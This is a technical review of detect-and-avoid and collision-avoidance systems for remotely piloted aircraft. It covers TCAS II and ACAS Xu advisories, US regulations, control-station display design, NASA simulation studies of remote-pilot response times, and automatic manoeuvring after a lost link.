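The crew then reports the advisory by radio in a set form: the name of the control facility, the aircraft's call sign, and "TCAS RA". From then on the controller may not give instructions that contradict the advisory. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the controller is also not responsible for separating that aircraft from other aircraft, terrain or closed airspace. The controller becomes responsible again when the aircraft is back at its assigned altitude, or when approved separation exists again and the crew has either reported the manoeuvre complete or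 carried out a new clearance.

The FAA rejects the common term "nuisance alert" for an advisory that seems unnecessary. A crew may be unable to tell in the time available whether an advisory is necessary, so they should comply with it.

### Who is responsible for the decision

According to the FAA, collision-avoidance equipment does not "alter nor diminish" the crew's responsibility or authority. A crew that disregards an advisory takes responsibility for achieving safe separation by itself.

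Airline crews may refuse to follow a resolution advisory in some cases. Stall, wind shear and terrain warnings take precedence over it. Crews may also decline if the manoeuvre would endanger the flight, or if they can see the other aircraft and are certain that it's the one that triggered the advisory and is no threat. This last exception is of little use to a remote pilot, who has no window.

A remote pilot may have a different reason to refuse an advisory. TCAS II cannot detect aircraft without a transponder, but the DAA system's radar can, so the pilot may hear "descend" while the traffic display shows a glider just below. Shively and Fern report that in a NASA trial, conflicts of this kind could lead pilots to ignore the command or fly the opposite way. They call this a strong case for ACAS Xu, which tracks aircraft with and without transponders. A rule requiring pilots to follow every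 advisory doesn't resolve the conflict for aircraft with TCAS II.

The law is also less clear about well-clear alerts than about resolution advisories. Under section 91.123 of the US regulations (eCFR's *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, July 2026 text), a pilot with a clearance may deviate from it only with an amended clearance, in an emergency, or in response to a resolution advisory from a "traffic alert and collision avoidance system". The section does not mention well-clear alerts.

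A 2016 draft of DO-365, which Fern quotes, would have the pilot coordinate with the controller "as time allows" and otherwise deviate to stay well clear. But an industry standard cannot waive a federal regulation. A remote pilot who turns in response to a warning alert before contacting the controller is presumably relying on the emergency exception. That reading seems reasonable, since section 91.113 also requires the pilot to avoid other traffic, but it would be better to state it in the text.

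The FAA has fixed a similar gap before. The regulations once allowed pilots to deviate from a clearance only in an emergency, with no exception for resolution advisories. In 1990 the FAA promised by letter not to act against pilots who deviated to follow an advisory, and in 1995 it wrote the exception into the rule. The exception probably covers ACAS Xu as well, because the FAA takes the older name to mean the whole family of systems.

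### What the control station must show

The display rules are in DO-365, not in the ACAS Xu standard. EUROCAE explains that the display is in the ground control station, so it counts as a separate article of equipment from the unit on the aircraft.

A typical traffic display, like the one Williams and colleagues built, shows the unmanned aircraft at the centre, surrounded by symbols for other traffic. The aircraft's heading, ground speed, altitude and vertical speed appear in a corner, and its planned route is in the background. Coloured bands along a ring of headings and a scale of altitudes show which alert a manoeuvre would set off. Yellow means a corrective alert and red means a warning. Green, or no band at all, means the manoeuvre should keep the aircraft well clear. During a resolution advisory, a TCAS II cockpit display instead marks the vertical speed to fly in green and those to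 avoid in red.

The outline of the first edition that Shively and Fern presented allowed the traffic display to be separate or combined with the navigation map. With a separate display, the pilot reads a safe heading on one screen and enters it on another. In the control station Williams and colleagues used, the traffic display was above the other screens, and the text of each alert appeared at the top of the screen the pilot watched most. To turn, the pilot typed a heading into a box on the map screen or dragged a marker. Accidentally clicking a waypoint made the box disappear.

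**Latency.** Fern and colleagues note that the alert thresholds also allow for delays in the system itself.

**Failures.** An empty traffic display can mean an empty sky or a failed sensor, and the pilot must be able to tell which. The ACAS Xu standard requires equipment to monitor its own condition automatically and continuously. Airliners show separate yellow messages for a failure of the collision-avoidance system and a failure of the traffic display. A partial failure can be harder to notice. If TCAS II switches to a mode without resolution advisories while one is in force, for instance because a terrain warning has sounded, the advisory disappears and no "Clear of Conflict" follows. The FAA warns crews not to assume they are safe when this happens.

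### Training and procedures

A certified display does not oblige anyone to act on it. In RTCA's description of operations, the requirements for pilots, controllers and training fall outside the equipment, so regulations and operators' manuals have to impose them. The document assumes a single remote pilot and does not divide the tasks among a crew. It does not apply to small drones, for which the FAA's proposed Part 108 has separate staffing rules. In Europe, EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standards For Detect And Avoid Traffic* (2024) sets out the assumed response of a remote pilot to well-clear alerts, for instrument flights in every class of airspace.

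ICAO has rules for licensing remote pilots. For airline crews, the FAA recommends classroom instruction on collision-avoidance systems and simulator practice in which crews show they can respond correctly. It does not set a formal flight test.

A remote pilot who gets a corrective alert has to choose a turn from the traffic display, which pilots with airline experience will have learned not to do. In a cockpit, the yellow traffic advisory that precedes a resolution advisory prompts the crew to look outside. The FAA advises crews not to manoeuvre on the traffic display alone because its bearings are too rough, so an aircraft converging at a right angle can appear to be converging at 45 degrees. When an unmanned aircraft carries TCAS II, the DAA alerts replace the TCAS II traffic advisories, so the pilot does not receive both.

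### One encounter from first alert to return

Suppose an unmanned aircraft with DAA and TCAS II is flying west at 8,000 feet on an instrument clearance. A light aeroplane is coming the other way at 7,500 feet under visual rules. Each is flying at 160 knots. (The distances are approximate.)

At ten miles the pilot hears "Traffic, Monitor". A band on the altitude scale marks the descents to avoid. The pilot stays level and puts off any planned descent.

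The light aeroplane then begins a slow climb. At eight miles the alert changes to "Traffic, Avoid", and yellow bands appear on both sides of the nose. The pilot must now choose a manoeuvre. Aircraft meeting head-on turn right, so the pilot chooses a turn of 30 degrees right, well outside the bands, and calls the controller, but the frequency is busy with another conversation.

Thirty seconds later, at five and a half miles, the symbol turns red and the pilot hears "Traffic, Maneuver Now". The pilot has to decide to stop waiting. The bands have widened, but a turn 30 degrees to the right is still open. The pilot sends the command and tells the controller as soon as the frequency is free.

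That would normally resolve the conflict. But the pilot of the light aeroplane has not seen the other aircraft and turns left, into its new path. The two aircraft are no longer well clear of each other. With about 25 seconds to go, the light aeroplane is slightly above and still climbing, and TCAS II commands "Descend, Descend". The remote pilot only has to decide whether there is a reason not to obey, such as terrain or other traffic below. There is none, so the remote pilot starts the descent within five seconds and reports "TCAS RA". The remote pilot descends even if the controller has just given an instruction to climb.

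After the aircraft have passed, the pilot hears "Clear of Conflict", reports it, and climbs back to 8,000 feet promptly but not abruptly, since a steep return could set off another advisory. The unmanned aircraft is still 30 degrees off its cleared course. Before turning back, the pilot checks that no band covers the heading to the route, because some pilots in NASA's simulations avoided the traffic but then lost well clear by returning too early. The pilot then agrees the return with the controller and selects the next waypoint, and the autopilot takes the aircraft back to its route.

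## How well do remote pilots act on the advice?

In NASA's simulations, remote pilots kept well clear of other aircraft in at least about 95% of conflicts when they had most of a minute's notice and bands showing which headings to avoid. They failed far more often when the first alert came late.

The experiments all used nearly the same set-up. A pilot sat at a control station built by the US Air Force Research Laboratory and flew one simulated aircraft along a planned route in airspace modelled on Oakland, California. Air traffic controllers, some of them retired, answered on the radio. Other staff steered simulated traffic into the pilot's path. To keep the pilots busy, the researchers also gave them chat messages and system faults to deal with.

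The experiments share two main measures. Response time is the time from the alert until the pilot sends a manoeuvre to the aircraft, although some experiments count to the first command and others to the last. The loss rate is the share of conflicts in which the aircraft lost well clear, counting only those in which it would have done so if the pilot had done nothing.

### Displays with and without bands

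*Pilot Evaluation of a UAS Detect-and-Avoid System's Effectiveness in Remaining Well Clear* (Santiago and Mueller, 2015) reports the first two experiments, which used 21 pilots with experience of large military drones. The first compared a basic traffic display with an advanced one, which added conflict alerts, a tool for testing a manoeuvre before flying it, and recommended manoeuvres. Pilots with the advanced display took an average of 34 seconds to send their final command, compared with 42 seconds with the basic one. *Detect and Avoid Display Evaluations* (Fern, 2017) reports that the pilots still failed to remain well clear in 44% of conflicts overall. They failed less often with the advanced display, but the results varied too much between flights for the difference to be statistically significant.

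The second experiment separated the advanced features. Pilots who had only traffic information and alerts lost well clear in 23% of conflicts, while those who also had the testing tool and the recommendations lost it in 5%. This difference was not significant either. Fern points out that the recommendations were built into the steering controls, so a pilot could accept one without entering a heading. The benefit may have come partly from having less to type.

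By the third experiment, RTCA's committee had decided not to make recommended manoeuvres a minimum requirement. NASA therefore compared ways of showing the pilot a range of choices. Mueller, Santiago and Watza (2016), in *Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance*, had sixteen active-duty military pilots fly four missions each, one per display, with six to eight encounters in a mission. They and Fern give different loss rates for the same experiment:

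| Display | What the pilot sees | Losses (Mueller and colleagues) | Losses (Fern) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Traffic and alerts | Just under 20% | 9% |
| Vector planner | An arrow that changes colour as the pilot turns it towards an unsafe heading | About 10% | 4% |
| Single-colour bands | All unsafe headings and altitudes, in yellow | 6% | 3% |
| Graded bands | The same, coloured by alert level | 4% | 0% |

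Part of the gap probably comes from how they counted losses. Mueller and colleagues hold the pilot responsible for losses to traffic that was already moving away and set off no alert. All the losses with the graded bands were of this kind, so excluding them would give zero, as Fern reports. Fern also records one near mid-air collision, with the information-only display, while Mueller and colleagues report none.

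The displays ranked in the same order on both counts. The bands did better than the information-only display by a statistically significant margin, but not clearly better than the vector planner. The experiment is therefore better evidence for giving pilots some guidance than for giving it as bands. There are still reasons to prefer bands. The vector planner gives similar information only for the heading the pilot is testing, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that some pilots spent too long searching with it. With bands, pilots could watch a red region grow towards their heading and have a turn ready before the alert sounded.

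Most losses were mild. Across all four displays, only 30% brought the aircraft within both 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically. In the rest, the two aircraft broke the 35-second time limit but turned away before getting that close.

Half the pilots in this experiment saw traffic with simulated sensor errors. The errors did not increase the losses but did cause unnecessary manoeuvres. When traffic without a transponder was passing a safe 500 feet above or below, its displayed altitude jumped back and forth across the 450-foot limit, and some pilots turned to avoid it.

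Monk and Roberts, in *Maintain and Regain Well Clear*, tested whether the display should also mark the safe headings in green. Five of their ten pilots had green bands. Those five took about 6 seconds to start responding, compared with 5 for the others, perhaps because a change of colour is harder to notice than a band appearing on an empty ring. They made up the delay while entering the manoeuvre, and each group had one loss of well clear. Green bands are optional under DO-365.

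### One screen or two

NASA also tested whether the traffic display should share a screen with the map and steering controls. In the first experiment, pilots with a combined screen had 20% fewer losses than those with a separate one, but again the difference was not significant.

The fourth experiment, in 2016, tested the draft standard's minimum display. Fern reports that pilots with the combined screen sent their first command 1.3 seconds sooner, a small but significant difference. The gap was wider for warning alerts, with a median of about 8 seconds for the combined screen and 12 for the separate one. Losses that were the pilot's fault occurred in 0.4% of conflicts with the combined screen and 1.9% with the separate one, too few to show a difference between the two.

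Pilots have a much clearer preference than these results suggest. In *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting*, Smith, Rorie and colleagues questioned the sixteen pilots in a later ACAS Xu study, and 88% preferred the combined screen. The pilots rated the separate screen as more mentally demanding and more frustrating, although they had responded just as quickly with it. Five still thought a separate screen was acceptable in some circumstances, such as when a single screen would be overloaded with data.

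### How much notice pilots need

In the first experiment, the first alert in 18 conflicts came in the last 15 seconds before the aircraft would lose well clear, and the pilots prevented only two of these losses. Pilots took a median of 16 seconds to send a manoeuvre even when they did not wait for a clearance, and 27 seconds when they did, so the time had usually run out before the aircraft began to turn.

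The third experiment showed a similar threshold. When the first alert came less than 20 seconds before the predicted loss, 40 of 75 conflicts ended in a loss. With earlier alerts, the loss rate varied little with the amount of notice. Most of the late alerts occurred because traffic had turned or changed height at the last moment, so the losses that followed were not necessarily the pilots' fault.

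Longer notice also seems to help pilots obtain a clearance before they manoeuvre. In the second experiment, pilots facing traffic with a transponder sent their manoeuvre about 77 seconds before closest approach, whether or not they had a clearance. Those with a clearance had received the alert earlier, at 102 seconds on average, compared with 91 for those without. Santiago and Mueller conclude that the amount of notice influences how pilots decide. Pilots seem to have had a moment in mind for the turn and spent any extra time talking to the controller.

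In the third experiment, pilots took about 24 seconds to respond when the first alert was corrective and 14 when it was a warning. Fern attributes the extra ten seconds to the call to the controller. The time budget behind DO-365 rounds these results to 15 seconds for the pilot and 10 for the controller.

These results show that pilots understood the warning alert, but they do not isolate its effect, because they compare conflicts that began at different stages rather than displays with and without the alert. ACAS Xu, which has no separate warning alert, provides a rough check. Pilots took about as long to respond to its corrective alert as pilots did in the fourth experiment, where they had both alerts. So the warning alert probably matters less in ordinary conflicts than in the few where the pilot is still waiting for an answer on the radio.

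### A radar that sees 3.5 miles

Smaller unmanned aircraft cannot carry a radar with the range that these alert times assume. In *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions*, Monk, Rorie and colleagues tested what happens when the radar first shows traffic at 3.5 nautical miles. Twelve active-duty pilots flew a simulated RQ-7 Shadow, a drone much smaller than the Reaper, at 60 or 100 knots. In each of four flights, they met four aircraft without transponders, coming head-on or from the side at up to 170 knots.

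The researchers compared two definitions of well clear: the 2,200-foot cylinder that DO-365 later adopted, and a 2,000-foot limit combined with 15 seconds of modified tau. The pilots did not know which was in use.

The remote pilots lost well clear in only two of 184 conflicts, one under each definition. They sent their first command about 12.5 seconds after a corrective alert under both definitions, more than 5 seconds sooner than in the fourth experiment. On these figures alone, the short-range radar looks good enough.

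The pilots gained some of that speed by not waiting for the controller's answer. With the cylinder, the corrective alert lasted an average of 23 seconds before a warning was due, and pilots had the controller's approval for 64% of their first manoeuvres. With the other definition, the alert lasted about 17 seconds and the approval rate fell to 51%. The rate in the fourth experiment had been 86%. Pilots usually called the controller, but the warning often sounded before they got an answer, and they then turned as they had been trained to. Monk and colleagues reasonably treat this as correct behaviour. The pilots stayed well clear, but they made between a third and a half of their first manoeuvres before the controller had approved them.

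A third of the pilots would have accepted an even shorter range, of 2.5 to 3 miles. But in the debriefing they insisted that their performance was "as good as it gets", and expected long shifts, delays in the link and a busier radio frequency to slow them down in real operations.

### ACAS Xu and the 17 seconds

Later work most often cites these experiments for a mean response time of about 17 seconds to the remain-well-clear guidance of an early ACAS Xu. *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019) SC-228 WG 1.3 Results Outbrief* (Monk, Keeler and colleagues, 2020) describes the simulation that produced this figure. Sixteen active-duty pilots each flew a simulated Reaper at 160 knots on four flights of about 45 minutes, with six scripted conflicts per flight. Four of the conflicts began with a corrective alert, and the other two were sudden and forced a resolution advisory.

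The 17 seconds run from the corrective alert to the pilot's first command and include the call to the controller. In the earlier head-on example, the aircraft close at 540 feet per second, so the distance between them would shrink by about 9,200 feet, or 1.5 nautical miles, in that time. If the corrective alert came at 8.1 nautical miles, the aircraft would be 6.6 nautical miles apart when the pilot sent the turn command. A DO-365 warning alert would not sound until they were more than a mile closer, so an average pilot has time to spare.

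This margin depends on detecting the traffic early. Aircraft broadcasting ADS-B appeared on the display 20 miles away, and when a conflict with one began with a corrective alert, pilots lost well clear 5% of the time. Aircraft without a transponder appeared only when the radar detected them, at 6.7 miles, and the loss rate was 35%. In *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu*, Rorie, Smith and colleagues (2020) report that the difference is statistically significant and attribute it to the radar's range.

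In head-on conflicts, the corrective alert lasted only about 16 seconds on average before ACAS Xu issued a resolution advisory, slightly less than the average pilot needed to respond. In 37 of 65 such conflicts, the advisory came before the pilot had sent any command. In another 16, the pilot manoeuvred before the advisory but still received one. Only 12 ended without an advisory.

Pilots seem to have responded faster to this traffic, in about 13 seconds instead of 18, but that average covers only the conflicts in which the pilot acted before the advisory. It leaves out the slowest responses, so a simulation that used 13 seconds as the typical delay would make pilots look quicker than they were.

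The losses were still slight, because pilots followed the advisories quickly. The study also used a deliberately hard case, since every conflict with non-transponder traffic that began with a corrective alert was head-on and fast. The 35% therefore does not estimate how often such losses would happen in service.

### Why pilots lost well clear

Nine of the losses in the ACAS Xu study involved aircraft with ADS-B and happened after a corrective alert had given the pilot time to act. One pilot returned to the route too soon, one chose a poor manoeuvre, and one spent too long trying to reach the controller on a busy frequency.

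The other six losses came from the display. ACAS Xu calculates which vertical speeds are safe, but the control station accepted only target altitudes, so NASA used a simple formula to convert the speeds into altitudes. When the guidance meant that only a faster climb would work, the display appeared to show that choosing a higher altitude would be enough. The pilots did so, but the aircraft climbed at its usual 1,000 feet per minute, which was too slow. Monk and colleagues say that the display should have marked every altitude as unsafe once the required rate exceeded what the aircraft would fly.

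The same three pilot errors appear in the third experiment, where better guidance prevented many of them. Among conflicts with the full 70 to 80 seconds of notice, pilots with the information-only display lost well clear in 9 of 36, and pilots with the other three displays in 8 of 96. Extra notice does not help a pilot who turns back too early, because that mistake comes after the first manoeuvre has worked. Bands help if they match the aircraft's turning performance. Two pilots using the single-colour bands still turned back too soon, possibly because the software calculated the bands for a different turning performance from the simulated aircraft's.

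In the short-range radar study, the same pilot caused both losses by changing altitude without turning. The simulated Shadow could climb or descend at only 500 feet per minute, so a vertical manoeuvre alone was unlikely to work.

### Following a resolution advisory

In trial runs before the ACAS Xu study, pilots could not reliably meet the five-second limit for a first resolution advisory. They took a little over 4 seconds to enter a climb or descent, but more than 7 to enter a turn and about 9 to enter both together. NASA then changed the control station to fill in the commanded heading or altitude automatically, so the pilot only had to check it and click "Send".

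With that change, pilots took an average of 2.9 seconds to respond to a first advisory, and 97% of responses met the five-second limit. Rorie and colleagues conclude that pilots could consistently meet this limit. That is true of this control station, but the trial runs suggest that pilots who had to enter the turn themselves would often respond too late. Even with the automatic entry, only 70% of responses to later advisories in the same encounter met the 2.5-second limit that applies to them. Most pilots accepted the automatic entry but did not want the aircraft to fly the advisory without them.

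Pilots also did not follow many of the later commands in a turn advisory. Each advisory gave four or five target headings on average, including the first. Pilots complied with 88% to 98% of the first headings but only 51% of the updates. When they didn't follow an update, it was usually because they were already turning in the right direction. In one encounter, a pilot spent 16 seconds coordinating with the controller and then had to follow six turn commands in a row. The developers changed the next version of the software to issue fewer updates. When a researcher flew a few encounters with it, the first change of heading came after about 11 seconds instead of 5.

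Pilots without a collision-avoidance function also followed urgent guidance well. Monk and Roberts forced losses of well clear, then showed pilots how to recover with either a green wedge of headings or an arrow pointing left or right. Pilots followed the guidance in 359 of 365 cases and took about 9 seconds with either symbol.

More recent work concerns ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters. In a simulation, NASA (2023) compared a mode that gives traffic and resolution advisories with one that starts with a corrective alert and bands. *Assessing Helicopter Pilots' Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Performance* (Rorie, Smith and colleagues, 2023) examines how well helicopter pilots used the system, and *Helicopter Pilot Evaluations of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xr* (Smith and Rorie, 2024) reports pilots' opinions collected in a motion simulator. The flight tests that Rorie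 and Smith describe ended in October 2023 and used two crewed rotorcraft. A helicopter pilot with the controls in hand does not have to type in a heading or wait for a radio link, so these studies are more useful for judging the alerts than for estimating how fast a remote pilot would respond.

### Which way pilots turn

When traffic approaches from one side, a pilot can turn towards it and pass behind, or turn away and try to stay ahead. *Detect-and-Avoid Maneuver Planning* (Wang, Wu and Monk, 2021) covers 231 encounters from the fourth NASA experiment, the short-range radar study and the ACAS Xu study. Pilots turned towards the other aircraft in 76% of them.

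Turning towards the other aircraft was usually more efficient. Wang and colleagues simulated these encounters and calculated the route that would return the aircraft to its flight plan soonest and the one that would deviate least from its course. Both routes turned towards the other aircraft in every encounter. In a wider set of 126 encounters, which included slower traffic and near misses, they did so in about two-thirds.

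After a pilot turns away, the other aircraft may be between the drone and its route. If the two are flying at similar speeds, the pilot has to fly alongside for a long time or cut across in front. Pilots are also most tempted to return early in this situation. The bands do not show this problem in advance, because they cover only the first manoeuvre. Pilots tend to choose the side that needs the smaller turn, which is the wrong side for some slow, converging traffic.

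The 76% is a limited measure of good judgement because Wang and colleagues included only conflicts that pilots had resolved successfully by turning. It cannot show whether pilots who turned away were more likely to lose well clear, though they did spend slightly longer off course.

### Bands or a suggested route

If the way back is part of the problem, the system could show the pilot a complete route instead of the headings to avoid. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches, using nine professional remote pilots. Researchers at NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, and Uppsala University showed the pilots videos of two encounters, with one drone crossing another's path at 90 degrees in the first and 45 degrees in the second. The display had ACAS Xu's bands in one set of videos and a route calculated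 with A*, a standard path-planning method, in the other.

Eight of the nine pilots preferred the route, and the ninth had no preference. The pilots also rated it significantly higher for competence and trust, and lower for perceived risk.

The videos made the bands look rather poor. The simulated pilot always turned to the nearest edge of the band, then turned back towards the original course as soon as the bands allowed. In both encounters, the drone turned left, away from traffic that had priority, and then wove back and forth. In the 90-degree encounter it eventually crossed a mile in front of the other aircraft, and in the 45-degree one it never got past and ended up flying parallel to the other aircraft. With the suggested route, the drone turned right once and passed 1.3 miles behind.

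Real pilots would not necessarily follow the bands like that. In NASA's simulations they mostly turned towards the traffic, and usually some way beyond the edge of the band. Stroeve and colleagues made the simulated pilot respond almost instantly so that viewers could see how each turn followed from the guidance. That is reasonable, but it means the nine pilots were judging the simulated pilot's habits as well as the display.

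The route system also had the planned routes of both aircraft, which ACAS Xu lacks. It could not plan this way around a glider that shares no flight plan. NLR developed the route software itself, and none of the nine pilots flew either system. The result is a good reason to test route guidance with pilots at the controls, but it does not show that they would stay well clear more often with it.

Stroeve and colleagues cite the three pilot errors in the ACAS Xu study as evidence of how complex the guidance can be. They leave out the six losses that came from the altitude display, which point to a simpler remedy.

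### Practised pilots and scripted traffic

All these experiments are small. The largest group was the 21 pilots in the first two NASA experiments, and most participants in the series were serving military pilots. Each pilot flew many conflicts, so the totals look more reliable than they are. One pilot accounted for both losses in the short-range radar study, so a different group of twelve could easily have produced none, or several.

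The loss rates are also hard to compare across experiments. The rate fell from 44% in the first experiment to about 1% in the fourth, but over that time NASA changed the definition of well clear, the alerts, the training and the counting method, as well as the display. Comparisons within one experiment are much more reliable.

The pilots knew to expect traffic, and in the ACAS Xu study they met two aircraft without transponders in every 45-minute flight. Mueller and colleagues quote an RTCA estimate of fewer than one such encounter per five flight hours in real operations, so the simulated rate was at least thirteen times as high. A pilot who has watched an empty display for four hours may well take longer than 17 seconds to react, but these flights were too short to test that. The controllers were also unusually helpful, and in the third experiment they had instructions never to refuse a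 manoeuvre.

NASA also gave each pilot only one aircraft to look after, although the control station can handle several and the Air Force laboratory has tested it that way. A pilot supervising several aircraft would first have to work out which one had raised the alert, and might have to leave another conflict half resolved to deal with it. Seventeen seconds is probably an optimistic estimate for that kind of operation.

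## When may the aircraft manoeuvre without waiting for the pilot?

Revision B of DO-365 allows, but does not require, an aircraft to respond to a resolution advisory automatically. It assumes that the pilot will respond manually to every well-clear alert (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*).

### From advisory to manoeuvre

Scheff (2018), in *Automated Collision Avoidance (ACA) and Automated Return to Course (ARTC)*, an inventory for NASA, searched more than 100 regulations, standards and research papers for requirements that a manufacturer could build to. The most specific come from a June 2018 draft by RTCA's DAA committee. Together they describe this sequence:

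1. **Trigger.** TCAS II or ACAS X issues a resolution advisory and passes it to the flight control system. Earlier alerts do not start the function.
2. **Start.** The aircraft begins the manoeuvre within five seconds, the same limit that applies to a crew.
3. **End.** The aircraft keeps following the advisory until the system reports "clear of conflict" or the pilot disengages the function. It also stops if it enters a region where the system suppresses advisories, or if a more urgent warning sounds, such as a stall or wind shear warning.
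4. **Return.** The aircraft flies back to its route, or leaves that to the pilot.

According to Scheff, the pilot can disarm the function in advance or disengage it during the manoeuvre, but Scheff lists no fixed period for cancelling the manoeuvre. A designer could add a pause for the pilot to veto it, but under a 2010 Eurocontrol requirement the warning would then have to come early enough to cover the pilot's thinking time and the link delay in both directions.

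The control station must show which mode the autopilot and the collision-avoidance system are in before, during and after the manoeuvre. It must also alert the pilot if the aircraft cannot achieve the commanded climb or turn. In earlier research that Smith and colleagues cite, pilots wanted a sound when the automation took control and a simple way to disengage it, such as moving the stick. The remote pilot reports the manoeuvre to the air traffic controller by radio, as with a manual response.

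Returning to the original path is harder to automate than avoiding the threat. "Clear of conflict" means only that the threat has passed, and the way back may still be blocked. Scheff found no source that explained how the aircraft should calculate its return, and very few manufacturers were building the function. Scheff's interviewees complained of a general lack of performance requirements and called the situation "the wild west".

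### The 2018 inventory against the rules of 2026

DO-365 has since settled the inventory's main question by making automatic response an option. According to Unmanned Airspace, the main additions in the February 2026 approval standard concern airport areas, radar for ACAS Xu, and dense urban traffic, so automatic response is probably still an option. RTCA (2026) planned to publish revision D in December 2026, with a new equipment class for ACAS Xr.

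ACAS Xr still assumes the same five-second response time. But the inventory describes resolution advisories as vertical, like those in TCAS II, while ACAS Xu and ACAS Xr also command turns. After a descent the aircraft only has to regain its height, but after a turn it may have to get back past the traffic it has just avoided. The missing guidance on returning to the route therefore matters more now than it did in 2018.

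The FAA has yet to publish its advisory circular on approving DAA installations on unmanned aircraft. In June 2026 it estimated that the circular would be complete on 26 June 2028. The FAA's *Detect and Avoid Equipment and Systems* (2025), a list of questions for applicants, does not specify whether avoidance should be automatic or need the pilot to act, but applicants must say which it is. If it is automatic, they must say whether the pilot can monitor the manoeuvre and take over. If the pilot starts it, they must explain what happens when the link fails.

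### When the link fails

After a lost link, an automatic resolution advisory may be the only protection left, because the remote pilot can neither see the traffic display nor send a command. What the aircraft can still avoid depends on its equipment. *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities* (Bleakley and Sunil) takes the classes below from DO-365B. The last two columns assume that the manufacturer has fitted automatic response wherever the class allows it.

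| Equipment class | Traffic with a transponder | Traffic without a transponder |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1: DAA alone | No automatic avoidance | No automatic avoidance |
| Class 2: DAA with TCAS II | Climbs or descends | No automatic avoidance |
| Class 3: DAA with ACAS Xu | Climbs, descends or turns | The same, if the radar detects it |

According to Diotalevi, ICAO's planned warning to military pilots about automatic avoidance also covers interceptors without an active transponder. That is a sensible precaution for the interceptor, but a glider pilot without an active transponder should not rely on automatic avoidance, because an aircraft with TCAS II would not react to the glider.

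Bleakley and Sunil simulated a lost link in the airspace around Rotterdam. General Atomics, which makes the SkyGuardian aircraft used in the simulation, paid for the work. The link failed during the climb after take-off. The aircraft changed its transponder code to 7400, which tells controllers that the link is lost, and flew at its last cleared altitude of 3,000 feet towards a planned holding point. About 20 seconds after the failure, the remote pilot telephoned the controller.

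A Boeing 737 departing from Rotterdam then came into conflict with the unmanned aircraft. The airline pilot ignored the resolution advisory, as the script required. The unmanned aircraft descended automatically, passed clear, climbed back to 3,000 feet and carried on to the holding point. The link returned after the aircraft had flown two circuits there.

The remote pilot didn't know any of this had happened, and would have liked the controller to mention it on the telephone in case the link came back during the manoeuvre. The controller knew only because the simulator showed active advisories on the radar screen, a feature real Dutch controllers did not have at the time. Without it, the controller would have seen the aircraft descend without knowing why, and the remote pilot could not have explained it.

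The participants also discussed whether the aircraft should have stayed at its new height. Climbing back could restart the conflict, but an aircraft that stays there may have left controlled airspace or may block several flight levels at once. The participants preferred the automatic return because controllers could predict it. There was only one scripted run, with one remote pilot, so it shows that the procedure can work but not how reliably.

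RTCA published DO-400, guidance on lost-link behaviour, in June 2023. According to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*, the document aims for procedures comparable to those for an aircraft that loses its radio. It becomes official guidance only if the FAA formally adopts it, and in June 2026 the FAA still listed it as awaiting action, with no completion date.

### NASA's 2023 test of automatic manoeuvring

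Smith and colleagues compared automatic and manual responses directly. Twelve helicopter pilots sat in a simulator of an electric aircraft that takes off vertically, flying at 120 knots under visual rules. They were not remote pilots, and they had a control stick and no controller to talk to. Each flew ten encounters in each of three conditions:

- **Manual.** The pilot ignored the early alerts, waited for a resolution advisory and flew it by hand.
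- **Automatic.** The pilot also waited, but the aircraft began to follow the advisory within one second. The pilot could override it by moving the stick, and press a button to re-engage it.
- **Early response.** The pilot manoeuvred as soon as the corrective alert sounded, and flew any later advisory by hand.

In the automatic condition, the aircraft also returned to its route by itself. NASA's software waited for "clear of conflict", then for every band to disappear from the display, then for another five seconds. After that, the autopilot headed for the next waypoint.

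Automation made almost no difference to separation. The aircraft lost well clear in 65 of 120 manual encounters and 68 of 120 automatic ones. These numbers are high because the pilots had to wait for the last-resort command. With an early response, losses fell to 9 of 120 encounters. Each of the first two conditions had one severe loss, in which the aircraft came within both 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically. There were no near mid-air collisions.

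Results were similar across conditions because the pilots responded quickly. They began a manual response after 2 seconds on average, only about a second later than the automation. They also turned faster than the automation, so they ended turn advisories about four seconds sooner. Smith and colleagues think these were probably the fastest responses one could expect, since the pilots met one advisory after another in otherwise empty airspace. The study is therefore of little use for estimating how much time automation would save a remote pilot.

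It is more informative about overrides. Pilots disengaged the automatic avoidance in 8 of 120 encounters, most often because a descent was taking the aircraft too close to the ground; this version of ACAS Xr had no terrain data. They disengaged the automatic return more often, in 14 encounters. After a turn, the autopilot sometimes tried to regain the route by continuing the turn into a full circle, which could take the aircraft back into the same traffic.

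Seven of the twelve pilots preferred the automatic condition, which is too few to tell which mode pilots in general would choose. On a five-point scale, they rated the effectiveness of the automatic avoidance 4.0 and that of the automatic return 3.6. Their workload was low in every condition. Remote pilots in the earlier ACAS Xu study were less willing to let the aircraft follow an advisory without them, but they had not tried it.

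### Reasons not to wait

Delay matters most for an aircraft that climbs or descends slowly. Bleakley and Sunil set the SkyGuardian's first climb or descent at 500 feet per minute, a third of the airliner rate. Suppose it meets another aircraft at the same height, and the advisory comes 15 seconds before closest approach. If it starts to descend after one second, it gains about 117 feet of separation. If it starts after five seconds, it gains about 83 feet, which is less than the 100 feet needed to avoid a near mid-air collision. An airliner descending at 1,500 feet per minute would gain 250 feet even after the five-second delay. These figures ignore the time needed to build up the descent.

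Remote pilots in the ACAS Xu study had more trouble responding in time to later advisories than to the first, so automation could help more once an encounter starts to change.

Pilots can also miss an advisory. In another of the Rotterdam runs, an airliner descended unexpectedly towards the unmanned aircraft, and the first alert came only 18 seconds before closest approach. The remote pilot turned left at once. A few seconds later TCAS II issued "monitor vertical speed", but the pilot was busy with the turn and did not notice. No harm followed, because the advisory required no change of height and the turn increased the separation. If the command had been to descend, the display would have changed more and the pilot might well have noticed it.

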